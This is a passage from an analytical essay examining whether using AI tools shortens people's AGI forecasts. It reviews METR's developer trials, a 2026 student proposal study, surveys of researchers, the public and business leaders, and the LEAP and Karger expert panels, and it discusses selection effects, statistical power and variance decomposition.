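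The economists' forecasts were even less accurate. They expected far more from AI than it delivered, whereas the exposure hypothesis assumes that outsiders underestimate current AI. The machine learning experts made almost exactly the same error, so knowing more about AI didn't improve the forecasts. Both groups may have relied on earlier trials in which AI saved a lot of time on short, self-contained tasks, without allowing for how well these developers already knew their code.

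The developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way, which helps explain their mistake. They may also have found the work less tiring with AI and confused this with being faster. Caplan was much better placed to judge because he had an answer key, a grading scale and the marks of a whole class for comparison. People are more likely to learn something accurate from using a model when they can check its output against something than when they have to imagine what would have happened without it.

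The speed result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but in February 2026 it reported that the method had stopped working well because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks for which they most wanted AI. METR estimated that AI made the original developers about 18% faster and new recruits about 4% faster, but both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger than this, and larger than a year earlier, because the trial was missing the tasks on which AI helped most.

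The finding about perception still holds. The later developers may have been right that AI was saving them time, but the original developers had felt the same way when it wasn't. A person's confidence that AI is speeding up her work is therefore weak evidence that it is. A belief in fast progress based on that feeling could still be correct, but the feeling isn't good evidence for it.

People who depend most on AI are the least willing to go without it for a study. This was a problem in the second trial and would be one in any future study of AGI dates. Trials that compare use with non-use will increasingly recruit people who don't care much whether they have AI, and their forecasts may be the least likely to change.

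### A before-and-after study from October 2026

In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) asked whether working with AI changes what people expect of it, a question closer to the exposure hypothesis. Thirty-five teams of undergraduate and graduate students wrote one-page research proposals on problems in language processing and machine learning. Some teams worked with AI and others without it, and all revised their proposals a week later. The students answered questionnaires before and after the project.

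The questionnaires covered eight subjects: confidence in using generative AI for research, overall attitude towards it, how helpful it is, how serious its problems are, how much it speeds up the work, how much effort its output needs, whether it improves the user's abilities, and how much to trust its recommendations.

After working with AI, students found it more helpful than they had expected and rated its contribution to their abilities more highly than before. But it saved them less time than expected, and they became slightly less confident about integrating it into research. Chen and colleagues describe this as recalibration rather than growing optimism. Patel similarly reported that his podcast tools were often quite good at the task but still troublesome to work with.

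The students were also right not to become simply more enthusiastic. Human reviewers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and those made with AI scored only 0.04 points higher (95% confidence interval -0.31 to 0.40). GPT-4.1's scores for the same proposals showed a larger advantage for those made with AI. Someone who asked an AI model to assess her AI-assisted work could therefore overestimate how much AI had helped.

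The study is small. Of the 55 people who answered at least one questionnaire, 37 answered both, and only 19 of the 55 belonged to teams that worked with AI. Even if all 19 had answered twice, a before-and-after comparison would usually miss an average change smaller than about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The analysis of changed perceptions also focuses on the students who worked with AI, so it can't rule out that the others changed their views in the same way as they learned more about research.

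The participants were also students working on machine learning problems in 2026, so hardly any of them can have been new to AI. The study measures what people with some AI experience learned from a particular project. An economist who had ignored AI for three years could learn something quite different from using a strong model for the first time.

### What a trial of AGI dates would need

Noy and Zhang measured feelings about automation, METR measured estimates of time saved, and Chen and colleagues measured opinions of AI as a research partner. None of these studies asked participants when they expected AGI. The disowned paper's claim about beliefs concerned productivity, so it wouldn't have filled this gap even if its data had been sound.

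A fairly cheap trial could test whether hands-on use changes people's AI timelines. The researchers would ask everyone for an AGI date under a fixed definition, then randomly assign them to three groups. One group would use a frontier agent on their own work for a few weeks, another would read an accurate report of what the agent did on similar tasks, and the third would do neither. Everyone would then answer the same question again. Comparing the first two groups would separate the effect of use from the effect of information, which Noy and Zhang's design could not do.

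A study of this would need more people to detect a smaller effect. People's forecasts vary from one survey to the next even when nothing has happened to them in between. Suppose the change in an individual's forecast date has a standard deviation of ten years. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an average difference of two years between two groups, researchers would need about 400 people in each group, compared with about 16 for a difference of ten years.

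A small trial could therefore show whether using a frontier model removes most of the 14-year gap between superforecasters and experts in 2022. It would probably miss the shift of a year or two expected from someone who only corrects her view of current AI. To detect an effect that small, researchers would need hundreds of participants or a question whose answers vary less than AGI dates, such as what AI will be able to do in two years.

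## Surveys linking chatbot use to expected dates

Surveys are weaker evidence of cause than trials, but they cost less and include people who would never volunteer to spend weeks working with an agent. One survey found that heavier users gave earlier dates, as the exposure hypothesis predicts, but its respondents were AI researchers and the forecast wasn't about AGI.

### AI researchers and conscious AI

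In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 838 American adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked both groups when AI would have subjective experience, defined as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", including perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain.

This question is about whether AI will be conscious, and most of the researchers didn't think AI needed consciousness to be very capable. A respondent could therefore expect AGI in 2030 and also expect that AI will never be conscious. Of those with an opinion, only 26% thought AI would need subjective experience to develop a significant scientific theory as well as a skilled human, and 10% thought AI would need it to accumulate vast wealth.

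Some respondents gave the years by which they thought conscious AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Others gave probabilities for 2024, 2034 and 2100, and the survey team fitted a curve to their answers to find the year it reached 50%. Respondents also rated how often they used generative AI on a seven-point scale.

Dreksler and colleagues then regressed each person's 50% date on frequency of use, age, gender, religiosity and political orientation. Among the AI researchers, more frequent users tended to give earlier dates, and no other variable was significant.

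| Use of generative AI | Researchers | Median 50% date | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 2075 | 2075 |
| Tried once or twice, not using now | 27 | 2088 | 2034 to 2100 |
| Every few months | 19 | 2055 | 2041 to 2100 |
| About once a month | 44 | 2050 | 2034 to 2100 |
| About once a week | 93 | 2050 | 2034 to 2100 |
| About once a day | 92 | 2048 | 2034 to 2098 |
| More than once a day | 151 | 2043 | 2030 to 2066 |

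The medians are a better guide than the regression coefficient, which Dreksler and colleagues warn against taking at face value because of outliers. Respondents could enter any year up to 9999, and a few very late answers can strongly affect a regression on averages. For example, the 27 people who had tried AI and stopped gave a median year of 2088 but a mean of 2349. A single answer near the year 9000 would produce about that gap.

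Among the 380 of 428 researchers in the table who used AI at least once a month, the median date gets only slightly earlier as use increases. The heaviest users' median is seven years earlier than the monthly users', but the middle half of the heaviest users' answers spans 36 years. Most of the apparent trend comes from the small groups at the top of the table.

The group with the latest median, 2088, also fits poorly with the exposure hypothesis, because everyone in it had tried generative AI. They may have stopped using it because it didn't impress them, or because they already thought it was a dead end. The 2088 median is very uncertain, since the group had only 27 people and their answers varied widely. Only two researchers in the survey had never used generative AI, which is too few to compare users with non-users.

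Dreksler and colleagues describe the regressions as exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. Testing five predictors in two samples makes ten tests on these forecasts alone. If the tests were independent and no predictor had any effect, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would still be 40%. The medians fall fairly steadily with use, which makes pure luck less likely, but I expect a repeat survey would find a smaller difference.

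Chatbot use could also have affected the forecasts without changing anyone's view of what AI can do. Among the researchers, frequent users gave more weight to an AI system's statements about itself when judging whether it has subjective experience. People who talk to a fluent chatbot all day may find it easier to imagine one being conscious, which could lead them to expect conscious AI sooner without changing when they expect AGI.

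### The public's answers

Dreksler and colleagues found no significant link between use and forecast dates among the American adults. This result goes against the exposure hypothesis, and it is the more relevant one because the hypothesis is about outsiders.

This evidence is weak, however. The public's answers included even more extreme dates than the researchers'. Among people who gave years, the mean 50% date was 2172 for the public and 2099 for the researchers, although both medians were 2050. Outliers like these can hide a real relationship or create a false one. Many respondents had probably never thought about the question, and according to the paper, such people may make up an answer on the spot.

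The survey did find that members of the public who used AI more often were keener on developing AI with subjective experience, more opposed to banning it and less inclined to think it would be especially dangerous. The contrast with the date forecasts may be partly technical, since a five-point agreement scale doesn't allow extreme answers like the year 9000. But it shows why a poll that finds users more favourable to AI isn't evidence that they expect it sooner.

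People can approve of chatbots and still worry about them. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. They found that 77% were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% were worried about the risks, so at least 47% were both.

The question closest to AGI in the American survey was about intelligence, defined as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. About 59% of the public thought AI probably had this already, compared with 40% of the researchers. Including those who expected it by 2034 raises the figures to 86% and 88%. So the public was no slower than the researchers to credit AI with general ability, at least under this loose definition. The published regressions don't cover this question, so it is unclear whether heavy users answered it differently.

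The public also thought that experts expected fast progress. The typical member of the public guessed that AI researchers' median date for a 50% chance of conscious AI was 2035, which was 15 years too early, but the public's own median was 2050.

### Business leaders and AGI

*Early Adoption of Generative AI by Global Business Leaders* (Davis and Li, 2024) surveyed alumni of INSEAD, an international business school, about both AGI and the use of generative AI. The survey ran in July and August 2023 and received 1,207 usable responses.

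About 31% of respondents expected AGI within five years and 58% within ten, while 11% said never. The median answer fell between 2028 and 2033. Respondents were mostly executives, owners and managers, and only 22% worked in information technology. Yet they expected AGI much sooner than the AI researchers, whose median forecast that year was 2047.

Eight months after ChatGPT's release, 68% of them were already using generative AI in their personal lives and 64% at work. Only 15% weren't using it anywhere. An advocate of the exposure hypothesis might attribute their early dates to this use.

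There are other explanations. The survey went to 62,870 alumni, and about 2% gave usable answers. People excited by AI were probably more likely to reply. The question, as Davis and Li report it, also doesn't define AGI. An executive who took the term to mean a much better ChatGPT could reasonably have answered "in the next 2 to 5 years".

Davis and Li compare AGI dates by industry and region but not by use. The regional figures allow only an indirect comparison.

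| Region | Not using generative AI anywhere | Expect AGI within five years | Say never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 16.4% | 29.5% | 13.5% |
| North America | 16.4% | 20.7% | 12.1% |
| Asia | 9.5% | 39.1% | 6.2% |
| South America | 18.8% | 46.9% | 9.4% |

Asia had few non-users and early expected dates, which fits the exposure hypothesis. South America does not fit, because it had the most non-users and also the earliest dates, though only about 30 respondents lived there. Expected dates differed significantly between regions, but AI use did not.

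Davis and Li suggest that Europeans may have expected AGI sooner than North Americans because they had less contact with generative AI. This would be the reverse of the exposure hypothesis, because use would make people more sceptical. But the same share of each group didn't use generative AI at all, and their rates of personal use were 66% and 65%, so there was little difference in use to explain the difference in dates.

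The industry figures don't support the hypothesis either. About 24% of people in information technology expected AGI within five years, compared with 33% in finance and 43% in communication services. The differences between industries weren't statistically significant overall, but nothing suggests that people working in technology expected AGI sooner.

Comparisons between groups can also mislead about individuals. Asian respondents might have given early dates for reasons unrelated to AI use, and the non-users among them might have given the earliest dates. A table of expected dates by each respondent's own AI use would avoid this problem, but it would not explain why users and non-users differed.

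### How a gap can appear without any effect of use

Suppose 200 people give a date for AGI. Of these, 100 are technology enthusiasts, whose mean date is 2035, and 80 of them are heavy AI users. The other 100 have a mean date of 2055, and 20 of them are heavy users. Suppose also that using AI has no effect on anyone's date, so heavy and light users within each group give the same mean.

The 100 heavy users consist of 80 enthusiasts and 20 others, so their mean date is 2039. The 100 light users consist of 20 enthusiasts and 80 others, so theirs is 2051. The gap is

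$$(2055 - 2035) \times (0.80 - 0.20) = 12 \text{ years}$$

A survey comparing only heavy and light users would show a gap almost as large as the 2022 gap between superforecasters and experts, entirely because of selection.

Reverse causation is a more direct problem, because people's forecasts may affect how much they use AI. Someone who decides that AGI is five years away has a good reason to pay for the best model and learn to use it. The 27 researchers who tried generative AI and stopped may include some who quit because they thought AI was a fad.

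The gap can also change as AI use spreads, even if nobody changes their forecast. If 30 of the 80 non-enthusiasts who are light users start using AI heavily because their employers require it, the heavy users' mean becomes about 2043 and the light users' about 2049. The gap shrinks from 12 years to between six and seven. Two accurate surveys from different years could therefore differ in how strongly they link use with early dates.

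### Controls and repeated surveys

In the invented example, comparing enthusiasts only with other enthusiasts would remove the gap, but enthusiasm is hard to measure. Suppose a questionnaire classifies 80% of people correctly and its errors don't depend on how much people use chatbots. Among the people it labels enthusiasts, heavy users would have a mean date of about 2036 and light users 2045. Controlling for this fairly good measure would therefore leave a gap of nearly nine years, about three-quarters of the original.

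The regressions by Dreksler and colleagues didn't control for enthusiasm or for the researchers' specialisms. A researcher who builds language models probably uses them more than one who works on robot arms, and may have chosen the field because she expected more from it.

Analyses also need to control for age. In Davis and Li's survey, about 3% of people aged 21 to 30 weren't using generative AI anywhere, compared with 32% of those aged 61 to 70. In the younger group, 66% were more excited than concerned about AI, versus 38% in the older group.

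People may also expect early dates because of what they have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) related AI experts' familiarity with AI safety ideas to whether they agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". A survey that measured both familiarity with these ideas and hands-on use could help separate their effects.

Some controls would make the estimate worse. If using AI shortens people's timelines by showing them how capable it already is, then comparing only people with the same opinion of current AI would remove the effect researchers want to measure. Using a good model can also make people enthusiastic, so researchers would need to measure enthusiasm before people start using one.

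That requires asking the same people more than once. With repeated answers, researchers could estimate

$$y_{it} = a_i + g_t + \beta u_{it} + e_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the date person $i$ gives in survey $t$, $a_i$ is that person's usual outlook, $g_t$ is the effect of news that reaches everyone, $u_{it}$ is their use of AI, and $e_{it}$ is everything else. The coefficient $\beta$ is the change in the date that goes with a change in use. The 30 people in the example who began using AI for work would show no change, and neither would those who didn't, so the estimate would correctly be zero.

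Repeated surveys of the same people account well for stable differences between them but less well for reverse causation. For example, a woman might read a report in March, move her expected date from 2055 to 2045, and subscribe to a frontier model in April. Surveys in January and June would show both changes but not their order, which monthly surveys would show.

Researchers would have an even better opportunity if a large employer gave agents to some offices several months before others, for reasons unrelated to what the staff thought about AI. They could then compare the offices almost like groups in a randomised trial.

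### Why frequency is a poor measure of frontier exposure

All of this assumes that the survey measures the right kind of use. The 2024 survey question covered "AI systems like ChatGPT, Claude, Google Bard/Gemini, DALLE, or Midjourney". The last two generate images, so an academic who used Midjourney every day to illustrate her slides would have counted as a heavy user even if she had never used a language model.

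The same scale would be even less informative today. Someone who has a free chatbot polish three emails a day would get the highest score, 6. An economist who gives a frontier agent a week's worth of analysis once a month, and checks the result carefully, would get a 3 despite having learned far more about what AI can do.

Enock and Margetts found that 64% of people who used chatbots at least weekly used them very often for practical tasks such as writing or looking up facts, and 31% used them for personal and emotional support. A fifth of the whole sample had tried an AI companion. People who regularly talk to a companion learn something about how human AI can seem, but little about whether it can do their jobs.

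Asking only whether someone has used a chatbot is even less useful. About 93% of Enock and Margetts' respondents had used one, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that they cite. Their figure may be higher because they recruited people through the online platform Prolific, and 89% of the sample rated their own digital skills as good or very good. In a sample like theirs, the few non-users are probably unusual in other ways too.

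A poor measure of exposure can also hide a real effect. Suppose frontier exposure correlates at -0.15 with expected dates and at 0.4 with frequency of use. If frequency of use is related to expected dates only through frontier exposure, its correlation with them would be -0.06. About 60% of surveys of 800 people would fail to detect a correlation that small. The null result for the American public is therefore compatible with either no effect of frontier exposure or a modest one.

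More specific questions would help. A survey could ask people which model they used most recently, whether they paid for it, and what the longest task they had given it was. It could also ask whether they knew enough to judge the result, and whether the model had done better or worse than they expected.

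## Expert panels in 2025 and 2026, after chatbot use had spread

By the summer of 2025, forecasters had had more than two years to try a chatbot. If the exposure hypothesis is right, the gaps between outsiders and insiders should have been narrowing. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the best source for checking this, because the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month since June 2025.

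Superforecasters' forecasts moved closer to those of experts, and by spring 2026 superforecasters gave slightly earlier AGI dates than experts did. The public's forecasts barely changed. Economists on the panel gave forecasts similar to those of the other experts throughout.

### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The experts are 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. Each survey has five or six questions, with background data and precise rules for deciding the answer. The institute pays panelists for each survey and offers prizes for accuracy.

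The economists are not typical of their profession. The institute invited highly cited researchers who study AI and technology, people who had attended economics conferences about AI, and members of a standing panel of leading American economists. Most don't build AI, but many study its effects, so they are less clearly outsiders than an economist who tries a chatbot on an old exam.

The people who accepted also differed from the people the institute invited. About 28% of the experts who answered had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, while staff of the top AI labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to correct for this, and the main results hardly change. But they weight on characteristics such as age, experience, region and affiliation, not on how much people use AI. Experts who find AI tiresome are unlikely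 to sign up for years of monthly surveys about it, and weighting on age or region doesn't correct for their absence.

### Group differences in the first three waves

The first three surveys included 68 forecasts for which it was clear whether a higher or a lower answer meant faster AI progress. These forecasts came from only 14 questions, because most questions asked about several years and several percentiles.

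Superforecasters and experts gave statistically indistinguishable answers to 69% of these questions. Superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. One of the largest differences was over self-driving cars. The median expert expected them to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 8%. Superforecasters were more optimistic about drug discovery. They expected drugs discovered with AI to earn 45% of the revenue from recently approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

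The public expected less progress than experts on 71% of the forecasts and more on 21%. For example, the median member of the public thought generative AI would assist with 10% of American working hours in 2030, while the median expert said 18%.

Murphy and colleagues also measure the gap between two groups by picking one person from each at random and checking whose forecast implies faster progress. The expert predicted faster progress 16 percentage points more often than the member of the public did, and about 10 points more often than the superforecaster did. Both gaps are small compared with the differences among experts.

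The comparison between economists and other experts is the most relevant here. Comparing four kinds of expert in pairs gives six comparisons for each of the 68 forecasts, or 408 in total. Of these, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, when about 20 would be expected by chance. Murphy and colleagues conclude that there were no systematic differences, and say this raises questions about the popular idea that economists are sceptical of AI progress and AI company employees are optimistic.

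With around 65 people in each group, a single comparison had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between experts and the public. But economists appear in 204 of the 408 comparisons. If they had been more conservative than all three other groups by that much, about 80 of the 408 results would have been significant. If the gap had been half as large, about 35 would have been, close to the actual 32. These figures are rough because the same people answered all the questions. Economists who study AI were therefore probably not as conservative as the public, but they could have been slightly more conservative than the other experts.

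This result also can't be compared with an earlier one, because LEAP began two and a half years after ChatGPT's release and the 2022 tournament didn't report economists' dates separately. Economists like these may have shortened their timelines after they started using AI, or they may have agreed with computer scientists all along.

### AGI dates in spring 2026

LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists first gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did.

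The definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same post describes AGI differently, as a system that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Forecasts also depend partly on when panelists expect the others to agree that AI has met the definition. Someone who thinks AI will meet it in 2040, but that the other panelists will take five years to admit it, should answer 2045.

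The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the dates without that assumption are later. A forecaster with the median expert's numbers gives an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it does arrive, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. Her overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is in about 2057 if we interpolate linearly between the two published dates.

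The change from 2022 is still large. The tournament's superforecasters gave 2060 for a system that could pass four fairly specific tests, 14 years later than the experts' date. Nearly four years on, superforecasters gave 2047 for something much harder, three years earlier than the experts' date. The condition accounts for some of this change, but probably not all of it.

Superforecasters were also more optimistic about METR's time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. The table shows median forecasts.

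| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This was already longer than the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

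The experts' two forecasts are hard to reconcile with a steady trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December means doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another one and a quarter doublings, or about nine months at that rate. The experts expected it to take until 2030, which implies a doubling time of about three years. These are medians from two separate questions, and some panelists may have doubted that METR would be able to measure an 8-hour horizon. Still, the experts clearly didn't underestimate current AI by much, and they seem to have expected progress to slow down.

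Both groups also expected AGI to arrive about 20 years after AI could do eight-hour software tasks. A forecaster who tries a new model and finds that it can already do such tasks shortens her forecast by two to four years, but the remaining 20 years depend on what she thinks still has to happen before AGI.

### How the same people's forecasts changed

The best evidence comes from panelists who answered the same question twice, in summer 2025 and again in Wave 8. They forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. The scale has ten levels, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists gave a probability for each level, and the institute calculated each person's average level.

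| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between superforecasters and experts fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months because the superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts. The exposure hypothesis predicts this pattern. The level that superforecasters most often thought likeliest rose from 7, the "technology of the decade", in the first survey to 8, the "technology of the century", by spring.

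The public's results, by contrast, count weakly against the hypothesis. The gap between the public and the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81, even though Americans could easily use chatbots during those months. This evidence is weak because chatbot use is a poor measure of exposure to frontier agents.

The average changes also hide a lot of movement in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of those who answered twice stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Using better models may have led some people to raise their forecasts, but something else would have to explain why almost as many lowered theirs.

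The Richter scale doesn't directly measure timelines either. Someone who moves their AGI forecast from 2045 to 2035 should expect AI to matter more by 2040, but so should someone who keeps the same AGI date and becomes more worried about cyberattacks.

### Whether LEAP records its panelists' own AI use

None of these results separates panelists who use AI heavily from those who don't, and neither do those from the later waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes Wave 9, which asked about catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic decline.

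Wave 10, in June and July 2026, was more relevant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports panelists' predictions of how much money American chatbot users would want to give up AI for a month. The median expert and the median superforecaster both predicted about $450 for 2026. Several panelists explained that a minority of heavy users would pull up the average by demanding enormous sums. These panelists had evidently thought about what heavy use is worth to people, but the published results don't cover panelists' own use.

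LEAP already surveys the same people repeatedly and collects their reasons in writing. It would need to add only one question per wave, about their own use of AI models, to compare changes in their use with changes in their forecasts.

### What Karger's economists expected

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found similar growth forecasts in every group. In the same survey, they asked separately what AI would be able to do and what would follow if it could do those things. This makes the survey the best source on why outsiders and insiders disagree about AI's effects.

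*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes three scenarios for AI's abilities at the end of 2030.

- *Slow:* AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- *Moderate:* AI does almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
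- *Rapid:* AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone has adopted it. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are today.

On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 14.0%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. Economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, superforecasters 45.0% and the public 40.8%. The next table shows the range of the middle half of each group's answers, including those of the 52 "AI experts", who worked at AI companies or on AI policy.

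| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 17–60% | 32–65% | 7–20% |
| AI experts | 17–60% | 30–60% | 5–20% |
| Superforecasters | 30–66% | 30–55% | 5–15% |
| Public | 20–60% | 30–55% | 5–25% |

The economists' ranges are nearly the same as the AI experts', so the differences between the two groups do not come from the economists expecting less capable AI by 2030.

LEAP used almost the same scenarios in its first wave, and Murphy and colleagues report that experts gave the rapid one 23%. This figure doesn't show that LEAP's experts were more optimistic than Karger's economists, because the two groups answered different questions. LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. A person who expects 23% of them to choose "rapid" may be almost certain that most will choose something else. After readers pointed this out, the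 institute changed how it described the result.

The groups differed more on what rapid progress would do to the economy. Assuming the rapid scenario, economists expected annual US growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, superforecasters 4.0%, the public 4.5% and AI experts 5.3%. The economists expected slow adoption. Even if AI could outperform people at most tasks by 2030, their median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 24% of working hours that year and 62% in 2050.

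### Who took part in Karger's survey

The researchers contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, but only 147, or about 3%, completed the survey, compared with 38 of the 54 superforecasters. The low response among experts is understandable because the survey took eight hours on average, though the researchers paid them $100 an hour.

The 69 economists in the final sample were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. Twenty-four worked on AI, 43 worked on growth and technology more broadly, and only two came from the group of famous economists that included Nobel Prize winners. The researchers weight the economists' answers by experience and continent, which makes little difference. But an economist willing to spend a working day thinking about AI probably takes it more seriously than one who ignored the invitation, and may well have used it more. The agreement between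 economists and AI experts could therefore be partly due to who replied.

### How the researchers divided up the disagreement

Tom Cunningham, a former OpenAI economist, argued in 2025 that people who expect ordinary economic growth and people who expect explosive growth disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", he wrote. If he is right, showing economists what AI can do should change their growth forecasts too.

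Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the spread of their respondents' forecasts, such as the economists' forecasts for average growth in the years up to 2030.

Each economist gave a median, 10th percentile and 90th percentile for growth, once with everything considered and once assuming the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a normal curve to each set of answers.

Next, they worked out what each economist must expect if progress isn't rapid. Suppose she expects growth of 2.5% overall and 3.5% in the rapid scenario, which she gives a 20% chance. Her forecast $x$ for the other scenarios must satisfy

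$$0.2 \times 3.5 + 0.8x = 2.5$$

so $x$ is 2.25%. A similar calculation gives her uncertainty. This step combines the slow and moderate scenarios into one. Between 11% and 21% of economists, depending on the question, gave answers that could not all be true together, and the researchers left these out.

Finally, they pooled the economists' curves and divided the total variance into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
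|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread comes from individual economists being very unsure, rather than from disagreement among them. Within the part that is disagreement, differences over what AI would do to growth account for roughly 50 times as much as differences over AI's abilities. Karger and colleagues conclude that, contrary to Cunningham, economists disagree mainly about the effects of capable AI. They get much the same result when they add the AI experts to the economists.

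### Why the result doesn't mean that economists agree about AI

The 0.3% is easy to misread. Economists disagreed a great deal about how far AI would get by 2030. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than 17% and another quarter gave it at least 60%. Their disagreement about capability contributes so little because of how the calculation works. The last row of the table equals

$$(m_R - m_S)^2 \times \text{Var}(p)$$

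where $m_R$ is the average growth forecast if progress is rapid, $m_S$ is the average forecast if it isn't, and $p$ is the probability that each economist gives to rapid progress.

The published figures imply that $m_R - m_S$ is only about one percentage point in 2030. If economists disagreed about rapid progress as much as possible, with half certain it would happen and half certain it wouldn't, the variance of $p$ would be 0.25, and disagreement about capability would contribute about 0.24 to the total. Disagreement about effects already contributes 0.36. Disagreement about capability, which is Cunningham's explanation, could hardly have been the larger source, because these economists thought rapid progress would change growth so little.

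The method can favour Cunningham's explanation when people expect AI to matter more. In the paper's invented example, two forecasters both think rapid progress would raise growth from around 2% to between 6% and 8%, but one gives it a 40% chance and the other 10%. Disagreement about capability then contributes 11% of the total variance, and disagreement about effects only 3%. So the survey shows that economists who expect modest effects disagree about those effects. It is weaker evidence about the disagreement Cunningham had in mind, between such economists and people at AI companies who expect explosive growth, because hardly anyone from the second group took part.

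Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also counts some disagreement about capability as disagreement about effects. An economist who thinks slow progress is likely will forecast lower growth within the combined scenario than one who expects moderate progress, even if they agree about economics. But median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart, so combining them probably explains about a tenth of the disagreement that the researchers attribute to effects.

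A more serious problem is that people reading the rapid scenario can imagine anything from AI that barely fits the description to AI that keeps improving until no task needs a person. Karger and colleagues accept that this would weaken the contrast with Cunningham, but they think it made little difference, because respondents who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. Cunningham could answer that this proves his point, because an economist who assumes that robots lag behind is imagining AI that can't do much of the economy's work, and she expects modest growth for that reason.

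The survey's figures also show that hands-on use might change an economist's growth forecast only slightly, even if it greatly changes her view of AI progress. Suppose she spends a month with a frontier agent and raises her probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, her growth forecast for 2030 rises by less than 0.4 points. The paper has some evidence of this pattern. LEAP panelists who answered in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities than Karger's respondents had, yet the two samples' economic forecasts were much the same.

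### Other reasons for the smaller gap

The superforecasters' shift is the best evidence for the exposure hypothesis in these panels, but several other things could have caused it.

The superforecasters may simply have read the news. Between the two Richter-scale surveys, AI companies released much stronger models, and METR published much longer time horizons. Superforecasters are good at noticing such changes, and they spent a median of 90 minutes per survey in LEAP's first three waves, compared with 44 for the experts. A forecaster could have extended the trend in METR's measurements and moved her date without ever using an agent. The superforecasters' forecast of eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years before the experts' date, suggests that they did this.

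LEAP itself may have influenced its panelists' forecasts, because the institute publishes each wave's results and panelists can compare their forecasts with everyone else's. Superforecasters who learned in late 2025 that experts expected more from AI than they did had a reason to move towards the experts' view. Superforecasters' forecasts had already converged with one another in the 2022 tournament.

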